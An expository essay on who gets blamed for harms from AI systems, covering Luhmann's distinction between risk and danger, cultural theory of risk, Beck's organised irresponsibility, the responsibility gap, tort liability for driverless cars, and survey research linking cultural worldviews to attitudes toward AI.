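# Who is held to have decided: blame, AI risk perception and regulation

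## The difference between a risk and a danger, and why it matters for AI

When an artificial intelligence (AI) system that drives cars, writes text or sorts job applications harms someone, several people and organisations have usually contributed, and observers disagree about which of them should answer for it. Some describe the harm as a gamble that a company took with its product, and others as something imposed on people who had no say. One tradition in sociology calls the first a risk and the second a danger. The choice of description may affect who pays compensation, which laws legislators pass and how readily the public accepts AI.

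Suppose a driverless taxi carrying one passenger at night fails to brake for a pedestrian, hits her and breaks her leg. The company put the taxi on the road knowing that collisions would sometimes happen, so for the company the harm was a risk. The pedestrian took no part in that decision, so for her the same harm was a danger. The passenger is harder to classify, because he chose the taxi over a bus but had no control over the brakes and probably no idea how well the car detects people in the dark.

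### Risk and danger in Luhmann's sense

Engineers and insurers usually calculate a risk as the probability of a harm multiplied by its size. If one taxi trip in ten million injures someone, at a cost of $1 million, the expected loss is ten cents a trip, whoever calculates it. In *Risk*, the German sociologist Niklas Luhmann instead treated risk as the possibility that a decision will cause unexpected and harmful consequences, where observers can attribute the decision to a decision maker. Attribution here means naming a cause, a decision or a party as the source of a harm.

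Luhmann contrasted risk with danger rather than with safety, its opposite in everyday speech. A risk, in his sense, is a possible future harm that someone attributes to their own decision, while a danger is one they attribute to something outside themselves, including other people's decisions. *Risk and Security* (Kaufmann and Wichum, 2016) explains that he rejected safety as the opposite of risk because nobody in a modern society can decide in favour of it: every decision, including the decision to do nothing, may lead to harm. For example, a company that keeps its driverless taxis in the garage avoids collisions involving them but leaves the streets to human drivers, who also hit people.

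Some writers who borrow the distinction drop that last clause. Iguchi keeps it in *Risk Sociology and the Fukushima Nuclear Disaster*, listing God, demons, nature and other individuals among the external sources of danger. The sociologist Stefan Selke (2019), in a lecture on the scoring of people by computer, defined danger more narrowly. He held that specific actors answer for risks, while dangers can be attributed only to the gods, nature or fate. By his definition, the taxi is not a danger to the pedestrian, because a company built it and can answer for it. The wider version is more useful for AI because almost every harm from AI results from somebody's decision, so the narrow version would leave hardly any dangers to discuss.

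Different observers can therefore correctly call the collision a risk or a danger, so nobody can settle which it was by examining the brake logs. Luhmann saw this as a lasting source of conflict between people who make decisions and people affected by those decisions. The pedestrian's position can also shift. If the company points out that she crossed against the light, it attributes the harm to her decision.

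For Paaßen, Alpsancar and colleagues (2025), in *Healthy distrust in AI systems*, a person takes a risk only if they know about the possible harm and have some control over whether to face it. A sixteenth-century sailor who knows about pirates and chooses to cross the Atlantic risks capture. A slave forced aboard the same ship faces capture as a danger, and a sailor who has never heard of pirates takes no risk either. The taxi passenger had some control, since he could have taken the bus. Whether he knew about the possible harm depends on what the company told him.

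The knowledge condition is doubtful as an account of Luhmann, though. Kaufmann and Wichum give the example of the ozone layer. Its thinning now appears as a consequence of the decision to use CFCs, a group of industrial chemicals, even though nobody imagined this when manufacturers introduced them. People can attribute a harm to a decision long afterwards, whatever the decision maker knew at the time. Suppose the taxi's software overlooks people pushing wheelbarrows, a case no engineer had considered. Critics can still trace the injury to the launch of the taxis. The company's ignorance may count in its favour when they judge how badly it behaved, but the harm did not come from outside the company.

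New technology also turns dangers into risks. In Luhmann's standard example, which Paaßen and colleagues retell, rain is a danger when nobody owns an umbrella. Once shops sell umbrellas, anyone who leaves home without one takes the risk of getting wet. Prenatal tests have the same effect, because parents who decline one have made a decision, whether or not they wanted the choice. Similarly, if a driverless taxi company published its routes, pedestrians would have to decide whether to cross those streets. People could then say that a woman who crossed one had taken a risk, even though she never asked for driverless taxis. They could say the same of people who rely on a chatbot despite the notice under its answers that it can make mistakes.

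For AI in general, Paaßen and colleagues say that practitioners take a risk when they use an AI system, while the people affected by its results face a danger. Their example is a health insurer that uses a computer score to raise a customer's premium. The customer may have good reason to distrust the score even if independent agencies have certified the system, because the insurer profits from overestimating illness. They add that Luhmann linked trust to risk alone. On this view, a person can trust only where they could have refused, so it makes no sense to ask the pedestrian to trust the taxi.

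### The parties

"The company" in the example is a simplification. Most AI products involve several parties, and arguments over blame often depend on which one the speaker has in mind.

| Party | Who this is | In the taxi example |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The organisation that builds an AI model or system | The firm that wrote and trained the driving software |
| Deployer | The organisation that puts an AI system to use or offers it to others | The taxi firm |
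| User | The person who operates or instructs the AI system | The passenger, who enters a destination |
| Bystander | A person who faces harm from an AI system without having chosen to build, deploy or use it | The pedestrian |
| AI system | The software itself | The program that steers and brakes |

One organisation can be both developer and deployer, and other parties may also be involved, such as the car's manufacturer, the dealer and the city council that licensed the taxis. Paaßen and colleagues count the people who decide whether and how to regulate AI among those who take risks. They compare this to nuclear power. Politicians who run reactors take one risk, and politicians who give them up take another, which is dependence on other sources of energy. Residents of the country next door face a danger, because they had no vote in the decision. A council that banned driverless taxis would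 also be taking a risk, since human drivers might injure more people than the taxis would have.

Some users decide much more than others. The passenger only typed in an address. An employee who sits behind the wheel to take over in an emergency is also a user, but she bears far more responsibility if she looks away. A person who asks a chatbot for medical advice writes the request, chooses whether to follow the answer, and is usually the one hurt if the answer is bad.

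Unlike the other entries in the table, the AI system owns nothing and cannot pay, and philosophers dispute whether it decides anything. Writers on AI nonetheless often present it as the source of harm. *The AI risk repository* (2024), a database of risks from the existing literature, coded whether the literature presented each risk as the result of a decision or action by an AI system or by humans. The literature presented AI as the cause of 87% of the risks involving false or misleading information and 60% of those involving breaches of privacy, which suggests less agreement about privacy. It presented humans as the cause more often than AI in every category of malicious use, and in every social, economic and environmental category except environmental harm.

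These figures describe how authors write, and their wording can leave out people who were involved. "The AI produced a false answer" can be true and still omit the firm that trained the system and the person who asked the question. If we say the taxi itself decided not to brake, then neither the company nor the pedestrian made the decision, and under Luhmann's distinction both can describe the collision as a danger.

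### Cause, decision, blame and liability

A person who says that the taxi company is "responsible" for the broken leg may mean that it caused the injury, made the decision that led to it, deserves blame or must pay. These judgements often go together, but any of them can hold without the others.

Causes are the most numerous. The software mistook the pedestrian for a shadow, a street lamp was out, the road was wet, and she stepped off the kerb when she did. Without any one of these, there might have been no collision. Far fewer of the causes were decisions. The developer's engineers chose how probable it must be that a detected object is a person before the software brakes. With a lower threshold, the taxi would have stopped for the pedestrian, but it would also have stopped for many real shadows, which could have harmed its passengers and the drivers behind. The taxi firm chose to run the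 service at night, and the council chose to allow it.

Blame is a moral judgement that a party is at fault for a harm, and a party can make the decision that led to a harm without being to blame for it. Someone may accept that the taxi firm's decision led to the injury and still not blame the firm, if it tested the cars thoroughly and they hit fewer people than human drivers do. Liability is a legal duty to pay for a harm or otherwise answer for it. Suppose the passenger saw the pedestrian, had an emergency stop button within reach and went on reading his messages. Many people would blame him, whether or not a court would order him to pay. In other cases a court makes a company pay although nobody thinks it behaved badly, and the money may come from an insurer that no one connects with the crash.

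Sometimes the cause of a harm is clear but no single decision stands out. Kaufmann and Wichum quote Luhmann on losses that build up from many decisions, none of which would have done the damage alone. Forty software updates might each make the taxi's braking slightly gentler for passengers' comfort, until the car can no longer stop in time. Luhmann was writing about ecological damage, and he thought that when such damage can't be attributed to particular decisions, liability fails too, because a court must be able to trace the harm to its cause.

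These distinctions affect how we should interpret evidence. A survey respondent who says the AI is responsible may mean only that the software failed, and could still want the developer to pay full compensation.

### The legal terms

The pedestrian's claim for compensation falls under tort law, which covers civil wrongs. The rules differ between countries and, in the United States, between states, but a few ideas recur.

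Negligence means harming someone else by failing to take reasonable care. The pedestrian would have to show, for instance, that the taxi firm skipped night-time tests that a careful firm would have run.

Strict liability makes a party pay without proof of carelessness. The American Association for Justice's *Driven to Safety* (2017) names it as the one new rule that might suit driverless cars, on the ground that a claimant "need only prove" that the wrong occurred and that the defendant is responsible. The association represents trial lawyers, whose clients would gain from such a rule, and its summary makes claims sound easier to prove than they often are. In many claims against manufacturers, the injured person must still show that the product was defective.

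Product liability rules hold makers and sellers responsible for harm from defective products, whether the defect is in the design, a single faulty unit or a missing warning. *Addressing Manufacturers’ Liability in Accidents Caused by Self-Driving Cars*, an article in a student law review, imagines a fully autonomous car that drives its only passenger into a wall. The passenger might claim against the manufacturer, the software developer and the dealer. He was not negligent in ignoring the road, because the car needed no driver, though failing to maintain the car could count against him. On that analysis, the passenger in the taxi is more like the pedestrian than the company, even though he chose the ride.

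Under vicarious liability, one party is liable for another's wrong, most often an employer for an employee's. If a remote supervisor at the taxi firm had told the car to drive on, the firm would be liable for the supervisor's mistake. Software is not an employee, so the rule does not cover its errors unless a court or legislature extends the rule by analogy.

A court can divide the loss according to fault. If the pedestrian's losses are $100,000 and the court assigns her 20% of the fault for crossing against the light, she recovers at most $80,000, which the developer and the taxi firm share the cost of paying. In some American states, a claimant who bears half the fault or more recovers nothing.

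People disagree about whether these rules are enough for driverless cars. Brookings' *Products liability and driverless cars* argues that existing tort and contract law can handle nearly all the legal questions, and that broad new liability statutes would only be a burden.

The rules also treat decisions differently. In a negligence case, the court examines how well the company decided. Under strict liability, the company pays because it chose to sell the car or run the service, however carefully it chose. When a court divides the fault, it attributes part of the pedestrian's injury to her own decision, which in Luhmann's terms turns that part from a danger into a risk.

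Lawyers do not always use "risk" and "danger" as Luhmann did. *Judicial Response to Ecological Environment Risk in China* (Sang, Liu and Zhao, 2022) describes a German legal scheme with three categories, which grew out of the Federal Constitutional Court's 1978 ruling on the Kalkar nuclear plant. Danger corresponds to traditional tort liability. Risk is a matter of probability, but someone can still be accountable for it. Residual risk is what no precaution can remove, and everybody must tolerate it. If a court had classed the taxi's rare failures as residual risk, the pedestrian would have faced a harm that came from other people's decisions, and none of those people would have had to answer for it.

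### The three claims

Many writers on AI and blame infer what courts and legislatures will do about a harm from how people talk about it. That inference combines three separate claims, each of which needs its own kind of evidence. The claim about wording concerns framing, which means describing an event so that some causes and parties stand out more than others. For example, "Taxi firm's car hits woman" and "Woman hit while crossing against light" can both be accurate headlines for the same collision.

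1. People attribute blame for AI harm in a regular way, for example more to the developer than to the user. Researchers can test this by giving people a description of an event and asking them to divide the blame.
2. Framing changes those attributions. Here researchers have to keep the facts of the event constant, vary only the description and assign people to the versions at random.
3. Attributions change law and acceptance: what courts award, what legislatures pass, and whether people use AI or tolerate it around them. This is the hardest to test. A survey may find that people who blame the taxi company also want stricter rules, but a general distrust of large companies could produce both opinions. Better evidence would follow a change in attribution through to a verdict, a statute or a change in behaviour.

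Any of these can be true while the next is false. Most people might blame the taxi company whichever headline they read. Or a headline might change whom they blame without changing the pedestrian's compensation, because the judge applies a strict liability statute under which blame is irrelevant.

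## Sociological theories of who gets blamed for danger

Between 1982 and 1991 social scientists published three well-known explanations of how people blame each other for danger, mostly with nuclear power and pollution in mind. Luhmann looked at whether a person had made a decision or only had to live with it. The British anthropologist Mary Douglas and the American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky looked at the kind of community a person belonged to. The German sociologist Ulrich Beck looked at the rules that institutions use to prove who caused a harm. All three theories predate today's AI, so anyone applying them to it has to derive predictions from their general arguments.

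### Luhmann on deciders and those affected

Luhmann's account of conflict starts from a weakness in the engineers' formula of probability multiplied by harm. He observed that people accept the result only if the possible loss, however unlikely, stays below a "disaster threshold", the point at which they would experience it as a disaster. Subsistence farmers, for instance, avoid gambles that could cost them their seed. He thought the threshold probably differs greatly between the people who make a risky decision and the people it affects, so the two groups are unlikely to agree on the calculation even in a specific case.

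A taxi firm with a thousand driverless cars and good insurance can treat a pedestrian's broken hip as an operating cost, but a pedestrian who is a self-employed roofer may lose her livelihood. Both can accept that the chance of such an injury is one in ten million per trip and still disagree about whether that is low enough.

Safety experts and their critics often respond to such disagreements by asking for more information or complaining that someone is withholding it. In *Pojem rizika*, the Slovenian version of the opening chapter of *Risk*, Luhmann described both camps as observers who believe in the facts and argue about how to interpret them. He argued that someone watching both camps can see that they draw different information from the same fact. Suppose human drivers in a city injure 80 pedestrians a year, and trials suggest that driverless taxis would injure 40. The company sees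 40 people spared. But the taxis may injure some pedestrians whom human drivers would not have hit, so a resident can read the same figure as 40 injuries that the company has accepted on other people's behalf. A larger trial would make the figure more exact but would not favour either reading.

Kaufmann and Wichum set out the argument that people's willingness to accept a threatening future depends heavily on whether they see it as a risk or a danger, and that the two views become harder to reconcile once the people in danger realise that the same harm is only a risk for somebody else. Safety information can therefore sometimes make a dispute worse. If the taxi firm publishes the confidence level at which its cars brake for a possible pedestrian, people may be reassured that the firm has thought about the matter, but they also learn that someone chose the number.

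People judge a risk afterwards by whether the loss occurred, so experience does not settle the matter either. Kaufmann and Wichum give the examples of the nuclear industry after Chernobyl and Fukushima, and speculation after the global financial crisis. A company whose AI has run for ten years without a serious accident may persuade the public that it chose well, but one accident can reverse that judgement even if the company had always stated the probability correctly.

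Declining to act does not avoid the dispute, since doing nothing can also lead to harm. A hospital that decides not to buy software for finding tumours in chest scans avoids the software's errors, such as missing a tumour or sending a healthy patient for surgery, but its radiologists may miss tumours that the software would have caught. Nobody knows how many, because that depends on how well the software would have worked in this hospital, and if the hospital never tries it, nobody may ever find out. For Luhmann, this uncertainty makes the refusal a risk. If a patient later dies of a tumour of the kind that the software finds elsewhere, her family can attribute the death to the refusal.

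The same applies if the hospital's board never puts the software on its agenda. Observers can treat an omission as a decision if it is clear enough to them what the board should have done. On this reasoning, regulators who delay an AI product should also expect blame, though probably less while few people know the product exists.

Luhmann, however, counts a choice as a risky decision only if the options clearly differ in the harm they may lead to. A walker who takes one street rather than another, and is under a roof when a tile falls, has only exposed herself to a danger. Luhmann was also reluctant to say that a traveller takes a risk by picking one of two similar airlines whose plane then crashes, because she did not accept a greater chance of harm in exchange for some advantage. Someone who picks one of two popular chatbots for its layout, and then receives dangerous medical advice, resembles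 the airline passenger. Someone who switches off a safety filter to get blunter answers has made a risky decision. Luhmann's theory therefore gives little support to companies that say their users accepted every risk of a product by choosing it.

Iguchi uses Luhmann's term "attribution conflict" to analyse the dispute over what caused the Fukushima nuclear disaster and who was responsible for it. Other sociological work applies the distinction between risk and danger to the European Union's AI Act. Luhmann's argument explains why safety data cannot remove the difference between people who decided and people who did not, but it does not show that the dispute over the taxis must continue. People also tolerate dangers that they consider small, and some opponents may change their minds if yearly injuries fall from 40 to 4. Kaufmann and Wichum report that Luhmann later suggested temporary agreements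 between decision makers and those affected. For example, a city and a taxi firm might agree on a year of service on certain streets, with a fund for anyone hurt, while residents still think the firm should never have come.

Critics often object that the distinction between risk and danger depends on the observer and so cannot settle who ought to answer for a harm. If the same collision is correctly called a risk for the company and a danger for the pedestrian, a judge has no reason to side with either. Luhmann's defenders can reply that he meant to describe how such conflicts arise, and that a description can be accurate without being a guide to action. Martínez García (2010), in *Pensar el riesgo. En diálogo con Luhmann*, makes the stronger claim that the distinction allows people to assign responsibilities in the first place, because it depends on whom they attribute a harm to.

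The history of the word "risk" supports this up to a point. Some of its early uses come from sea trade contracts that set out who would bear a loss. But those merchants, unlike the pedestrian, had agreed to the terms. Showing that the company should pay her requires a further principle, such as that whoever profits from a risk should cover the losses. Luhmann's theory does not supply one, so it is better suited to predicting disputes over AI than to judging them.

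### Douglas and Wildavsky on how communities select dangers

Luhmann's theory does not obviously explain why two pedestrians on the same street would disagree about driverless taxis when neither had any say in them. Douglas and Wildavsky offered an explanation for this kind of disagreement in *Risk and Culture* (1982). They argued that every community faces more dangers than it can attend to, so it tends to select those that let it hold someone to account for breaking its rules.

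Their best-known example is the Lele, a people in what is now the Democratic Republic of the Congo, among whom Douglas had done fieldwork. The Lele suffered from fevers, tuberculosis, leprosy and other diseases, but worried mainly about lightning, barrenness and bronchitis. When one of these struck, they usually considered the victim innocent and blamed the misfortune on some immoral act by a powerful leader or village elder. Douglas and Wildavsky accepted that these dangers were real, but wanted to explain why the Lele singled them out and how blame for them kept powerful men in check.

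The theory suggests looking at worries about AI in the same way. Residents of a town that distrusts large companies may talk constantly about AI firms collecting their data and hardly ever about neighbours who use AI to forge references. Both may happen, but only the data collection gives residents a reason to hold large companies to account.

Douglas classified ways of life along two dimensions, group and grid, to explain why communities differ. Marris, Langford and O'Riordan (1996), in *Integrating Sociological and Psychological Approaches to Public Perceptions of Environmental Risks*, describe group as the extent to which a person belongs to a bounded unit whose decisions limit her own choices. They describe grid as the extent to which outside rules prescribe how she lives, for instance by laying down what people of her age, sex or rank may do. The two are independent. An army regiment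 is high on both, while a commune whose members share everything and recognise no ranks is high on group and low on grid. A freelance trader is low on both. A temporary worker who follows a strict shift plan, knows none of her colleagues and has no say in the rules is low on group and high on grid.

Each combination goes with a way of life. The worries in this table follow Marris and colleagues, and the likely targets of blame are inferences from those worries.

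| Way of life | Group | Grid | Main worry or attitude | Likely target of blame after a driverless taxi hits a pedestrian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchist | High | High | Threats to social order, such as crime | Whoever broke a rule: an engineer who skipped a required test, or a pedestrian who crossed against the light |
| Egalitarian | High | Low | Harm from powerful and secretive institutions, and irreversible global catastrophes | The company, and the council that let it in |
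| Individualist | Low | Low | Interference with people's freedom to bargain | The particular person or firm that chose badly |
| Fatalist | Low | High | Little sense that anyone like them can influence events | Bad luck, or nobody in particular |

Hierarchists tend to trust large institutions, so they worry little about a technology that experts have approved and manage. Egalitarians are suspicious of anyone in authority, including experts, because concentrated power conflicts with equality. If this is right, a government licence for the taxis should make hierarchists blame the company less after a crash. It should do little to calm egalitarians, who may also blame the licensing office. Individualists are harder to predict, because they could blame a careless company as readily as a careless passenger, and object to new rules in either case.

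Critics say that cultural theory can explain people's choices after they have made them but can't predict them, because it can account for opposite choices. For example, developers of open-weight AI models publish the trained parameters so that anyone can run the models. If egalitarians welcome such models, a cultural theorist can say that they like to see power taken away from large companies, and if they oppose them, that they fear an irreversible catastrophe.

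The best reply is to measure people's ways of life first, with general questions about society, and to state in advance which dangers the theory predicts each group will fear. Researchers have built survey scales for this purpose. Marris and colleagues used such questions in a survey of 201 people in Norfolk, England, and found that each of the four outlooks went with a pattern of worries consistent with the theory. So the theory can make testable predictions. But cultural outlook explained at most 14% of the variance in how risky people considered the hazards. Ratings of the hazards' own qualities, such as whether people face them voluntarily, explained as much as 50% in some cases.

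That comparison is a little unfair to Douglas and Wildavsky. Someone who has just rated nuclear power as uncontrollable will probably also rate it as very risky, because both questions concern nuclear power and one answer influences the other. Questions about society in general lack this direct link to the risk rating. According to the theory, living in a certain kind of community gives people a certain outlook, and that outlook makes them favour that kind of community. But the survey can't show that this explanation is correct. A correlation between outlook and worry fits it, but would also appear if, say, education or party loyalty shaped both.

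### Beck on organised irresponsibility

The Lele could always find someone to blame, whereas Beck wrote about societies in which many people know that human decisions caused a harm but cannot hold anyone accountable for it.

Beck's *Risk Society*, which appeared soon after the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, argued that advanced industry produces risks as systematically as it produces wealth. Columbus took a personal risk when he sailed west, but radioactive waste threatens people who made no such choice. Beck called such threats "risks", although most of them are dangers in Luhmann's sense. One of his examples was the death of forests. Norway and Sweden had hardly any heavily polluting industry, but pollution from other industrialised countries was killing their trees. A Swedish forester could name the general cause but had little hope of tracing the pollution that killed a particular tree to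 its source.

In a 1988 book, Beck used the term "organised irresponsibility" for a condition in which many organisations contribute to a harm and none of them has to answer for it. He called it organised because he thought institutions bring it about through their own rules, above all the rules on who must prove a harm and what counts as proof. If a victim has to show which party caused the damage, each additional contributor makes this harder. Each can blame the others or say that it stayed within an official limit.

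AI products often have long chains of contributors. Suppose a bank wrongly refuses a woman a mortgage. A data broker sold records that confused her with a debtor of the same name, a developer trained a scoring model on those records, a consultancy adjusted the model for the bank, and a clerk confirmed the refusal after a ten-second look. The broker had warned its customers that the records contained errors, the developer had told the bank to check every refusal, the consultancy had followed the industry standard, and the clerk had followed the bank's procedure. The woman still has no mortgage, and she has little chance of successfully suing anyone.

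Luhmann also noticed harms that build up from many decisions. According to Kaufmann and Wichum, he traced the ecological crisis to the division of modern society into separate systems such as law, politics, business and science, with no centre controlling them. He did not think better ethics or stricter laws would solve it. Beck's diagnosis leaves more room for reform, because institutions can change their rules of proof. If the law made the bank answer for the whole chain, the woman could recover her losses without learning who had made the mistake, and the bank could then argue with its suppliers about who should bear the cost.

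Many legal systems already let a victim claim the entire loss from one of several wrongdoers. Organised irresponsibility is therefore a matter of degree, and Beck's general statements overstate it. A more modest version is plausible and easier to test: victims of AI harm will be compensated less often when more parties contribute to the harm, unless the law relieves victims of proving who did what.

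Beck also disagreed that a society's culture determines which dangers it takes seriously. He held that dangers have an objective force of their own. On his view, a long series of serious AI accidents should eventually worry hierarchists and individualists as well as egalitarians. Douglas and Wildavsky's theory suggests that the groups would go on disagreeing, at least about whom the accidents discredit.

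### The responsibility gap

*The responsibility gap* (2004), by the philosopher Andreas Matthias, raises a related worry about machines that learn. It argues that people can fairly be held responsible for a machine only if they can predict and control what it does. With an ordinary machine, they usually can. If a lift drops, the designer is at fault if the brake was badly designed, and the user is at fault if they overloaded it. But a machine that learns from experience develops rules that nobody wrote. Its manufacturer and operator cannot, even in principle, predict everything it will do, so Matthias thought it unjust to hold them responsible for the results. Unless society gave up such machines, which he considered unrealistic, it would face harms for which nobody is responsible under the traditional concepts.

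This resembles organised irresponsibility, since in both cases nobody answers for a harm, but the causes differ. If an inventor builds a learning taxi alone, owns it and runs it in her home town, she is the only possible defendant and proof is not difficult, so Beck's problem does not arise. Matthias would still say that she could not have predicted what the taxi learned. If forty suppliers contribute to a taxi with simple, hand-written software and all blame each other, its behaviour is predictable and Matthias's argument doesn't apply, but the victim may still get nothing. The mortgage case may involve both problems. New rules of proof would help with the suppliers, but they would not make the inventor's taxi more predictable.

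One of several objections to Matthias's argument is that he asks for too much foresight. The inventor cannot know that her taxi will fail to recognise a man carrying a ladder at dusk, but she knows that it will sometimes fail to recognise people, and she decided to put it on the road. We blame an owner who lets his aggressive dog run loose, even though he could not have said whom it would bite. The objection seems right for most accidents with driverless cars. It works less well for general-purpose AI systems, which may cause kinds of harm that nobody had thought of, although a developer who releases a system without knowing what it can do might deserve blame for that.

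Others say that strict liability would close the responsibility gap for compensation but not for blame. The philosopher John Danaher has argued that the gap in blame matters because people who suffer a serious wrong want to find someone who deserves punishment. When a robot caused the harm, there may be no such person, so they may turn on a scapegoat. Daniel Tigard, in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), denied that there is a gap. In his view, our ways of holding others responsible are varied and flexible enough to cope with new technology. For example, we can demand an explanation even if no one foresaw the harm.

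In Luhmann's terms, observers can attribute the crash to the inventor's decision whether or not she foresaw it. Matthias questions whether they can fairly blame her for it. People might blame her even if it is unfair, so his argument predicts their behaviour only if most of them share his view that responsibility requires control.

### Predictions for AI

| Source of the prediction | Prediction | Evidence against it |
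|---|---|---|
| Luhmann, on deciders and those affected | People who chose an AI system accept it more readily than people who had no say, even after both have read the same safety data | The data removes the difference |
| Luhmann, on refusing to decide | People also blame an organisation that rejects an AI system, if they believe the system would have prevented a harm | They blame only organisations that use AI |
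| Douglas and Wildavsky | Official approval of an AI system reduces blame for the company more among hierarchists than among egalitarians | Approval has the same effect on both |
| Beck | The more organisations contribute to an AI harm, the less often the victim gets compensation, unless the law eases the burden of proof | Victims succeed as often against five contributors as against one |
| Matthias, if most people share his view of control | People blame a developer less for behaviour that a system learned than for behaviour that an engineer wrote into it | They blame the developer equally for both |

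## Surveys linking cultural worldviews to opinions about AI

Researchers who test Douglas and Wildavsky's theory with questionnaires measure people's cultural worldviews, meaning their preferences about how society should be organised. Much of this work has concerned nuclear power, climate change and other environmental hazards. The most detailed application to AI comes from O'Shaughnessy, Schiff and colleagues (2023), in *What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?*

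### Turning ways of life into survey scales

In a 1990 doctoral thesis at Berkeley, Karl Dake measured worldviews by asking people how far they agreed with statements, such as that society should share wealth more evenly. Each way of life has its own list of statements. A person can score high on several lists, and early users of such scales found that many people did.

The legal scholar Dan Kahan and his colleagues replaced the lists with two axes. The grid axis runs from hierarchy to egalitarianism, and the group axis runs from individualism to communitarianism. Nobody can be classed as both a hierarchist and an egalitarian. Critics object that fatalism has no scale of its own and that hierarchy becomes just the opposite of egalitarianism.

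The political scientist Hank Jenkins-Smith and his colleagues wrote one short paragraph for each way of life. *Artificial Intelligence Aversion in Public Policy* (Livingston 2024), a dissertation that Jenkins-Smith helped to examine, used four such paragraphs. The egalitarian one says that equal opportunities are not enough and that outcomes should also be more equal. The fatalist one says that life is unpredictable and it is best to go with the flow. Respondents rate from 0 to 10 how well each paragraph describes them.

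The choice of method can change how a researcher classifies someone. A head nurse might want clear ranks on her ward and a more equal society. On Dake's lists, she scores high for both hierarchy and egalitarianism. On Kahan's first axis, she scores near the middle, like people who care about neither. If she gives 8 to the hierarchist paragraph and 7 to the egalitarian one, a researcher who counts only the highest rating classifies her as a hierarchist.

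When American respondents completed all three kinds of measure, their scores agreed only moderately. The short paragraphs were better at distinguishing individualists from hierarchists, while the longer lists explained more of the variation in how risky people considered ten hazards. No measure was consistently best at predicting which group would worry more.

Douglas treated grid and group as independent, but on Kahan's scales, Americans who favour hierarchy also tend to favour individualism. The two scales correlated at about 0.3 in Kahan's early samples and at 0.74 in another American study, where they shared more than half of their variance.

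Another problem is that people tend to agree with whatever statement a survey presents. In Livingston's sample, the average ratings were 6.60 for the individualist paragraph, 5.94 for the hierarchist, 5.81 for the egalitarian and 5.15 for the fatalist. All four are above the midpoint, even though loyalty to the group is important in the hierarchist paragraph and groups matter little in the individualist one.

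The oldest criticism is that worldviews explain very little. Researchers measure this by the share of variance explained (R²), which is 0% if knowing people's worldviews does not help predict their answers and 100% if it predicts them perfectly. Critics put the figure for worldviews and perceived risk at 5–10%, so the 14% that Marris and colleagues found in Norfolk was comparatively high. The critics also calculated that allowing for random error in the scales would only raise 5% to about 7%.

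Even 5% can matter in politics. Suppose that half the people in a town support driverless taxis, and that half of them are egalitarians. If that difference in worldview explains 5% of the variance in support, about 61% of one group and 39% of the other support the taxis. Nobody could safely guess one resident's opinion from her worldview, but a candidate for the council would want to know which group was more supportive.

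In *Cultural Cognition as a Conception of the Cultural Theory of Risk*, Kahan gave a different answer to critics who said that his scales strayed from Douglas and Wildavsky's theory. He argued that the scales should be judged by whether they help to make sense of differences between individuals. That standard is reasonable for a pollster, but if the scales predict opinions without measuring grid and group, we learn little from their success about whether Douglas and Wildavsky were right.

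### The survey by O'Shaughnessy and colleagues

O'Shaughnessy and colleagues ran two online surveys in April and May 2021, about a year and a half before ChatGPT's release. One sampled 3,524 American adults, with quotas for age, gender, ethnicity and region. The other sampled 425 students who had just finished an AI course in an online master's programme at Georgia Tech. Most of the students worked in computing, but only about 12% worked directly in AI.

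The researchers measured worldviews before mentioning AI, so that opinions about AI would not affect the answers. They measured individualism and egalitarianism with four statements each, adapted from Kahan's scales. They also measured general risk aversion and techno-scepticism, meaning discomfort with new technology and distrust of the people who develop it. They call all four "cultural values", but only individualism and egalitarianism come from Douglas and Wildavsky's theory. Techno-scepticism is much closer to the opinions the researchers are trying to explain, because someone who agrees that technology "has become dangerous and unmanageable" has already partly given an opinion about AI.

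Respondents then read a short definition of AI and answered five questions about whether it would benefit them, would benefit society, should be used, should be carefully managed, and should be regulated by the government. They answered the same questions about particular uses of AI, after reading one argument for and one against each. The six uses were predictive policing, the automation of work, medical diagnosis, self-driving cars, personalised recommendations and autonomous weapons. Each adult in the public sample saw three of them, and each student saw all six.

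To analyse the public's answers, the researchers used a structural equation model, which is a set of linked regressions that a computer estimates together. The model treats egalitarianism as something nobody can observe directly, and infers it from what a person's answers to the four egalitarian statements have in common. It then links the worldviews to the answers about AI. In simplified form:

- expected benefit = *a* × worldview + *b* × demographic traits + error
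- support = *c* × worldview + *d* × expected benefit + *e* × demographic traits + error

A worldview can therefore affect support directly, through *c*, or indirectly, by changing how much benefit people expect. The indirect effect is *a* × *d*. For example, if one step up the egalitarianism scale raises expected benefit by 0.3, and a one-step increase in expected benefit raises support by 0.5, the indirect effect is 0.15. If the direct effect is 0.1, the total effect is 0.25.

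The computer looks for the coefficients that bring the correlations implied by the model as close as possible to those in the data. Fitting the model this way does not show that the effects run in the direction the researchers assumed. People may expect to benefit from AI because they already like it, and a model that assumed this direction might fit equally well.

To see how much the four values contributed, the researchers refitted the model with all paths from those values to the five answers set to zero. They kept the demographic traits, including political orientation, in the model.

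| Answer about AI in general | R², full model | R², without paths from the four values |
|---|---|---|
| It will benefit me | 0.274 | 0.134 |
| It will benefit society | 0.262 | 0.110 |
| It should be used | 0.470 | 0.461 |
| It should be carefully managed | 0.235 | 0.090 |
| The government should regulate it | 0.201 | 0.084 |

The explained variance for government regulation fell by more than half, from 0.201 to 0.084. The figure for use hardly changed because the equation still included expected benefit, which predicts support for use very well. Worldviews helped to explain who expected to benefit, so expected benefit already accounted for much of their influence on support for use.

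The figures for use are also less trustworthy than the others. When the researchers removed the paths from expected benefit instead, the R² for use rose from 0.470 to 0.774, although removing a predictor from an ordinary regression cannot improve the fit. The researchers advise caution about this figure because the model reproduced the spread of answers on use poorly.

The drop for regulation looks sounder, but it reflects all four values together, and techno-scepticism and risk aversion could account for much of it. It would therefore be wrong to read the 12% difference between the two figures as the share of variance in support for regulation that cultural worldviews explain.

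Expected benefit had much less influence on support for regulating AI than on support for using it. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues concluded that opinions about governing AI have more to do with general preferences about regulation, as reflected in political orientation and individualism. People with higher incomes or analytical jobs expected more benefit for themselves and were more likely to want regulation. Older and more conservative respondents expected less benefit from AI and were less willing to see it used, but were also less willing to let the government regulate it, so voters' distrust of AI is not enough to show that they want a law against it.

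The students' support for the use of AI was 1.17 points higher than the public's on a five-point scale, but the two groups supported government regulation almost equally. The students were also younger, richer, more often male, more egalitarian and less individualistic, so their training may not explain why they supported AI use more.

### Why egalitarians favoured AI

O'Shaughnessy and colleagues found that more egalitarian respondents expected to benefit more from AI and tended to support its use more. Earlier research on other technologies had mostly found egalitarians to be more sceptical than other people. O'Shaughnessy's team suggested that egalitarians may see automated systems as a check on hierarchy. For example, an egalitarian might prefer a computer to a bank manager who favours his friends when making loans.

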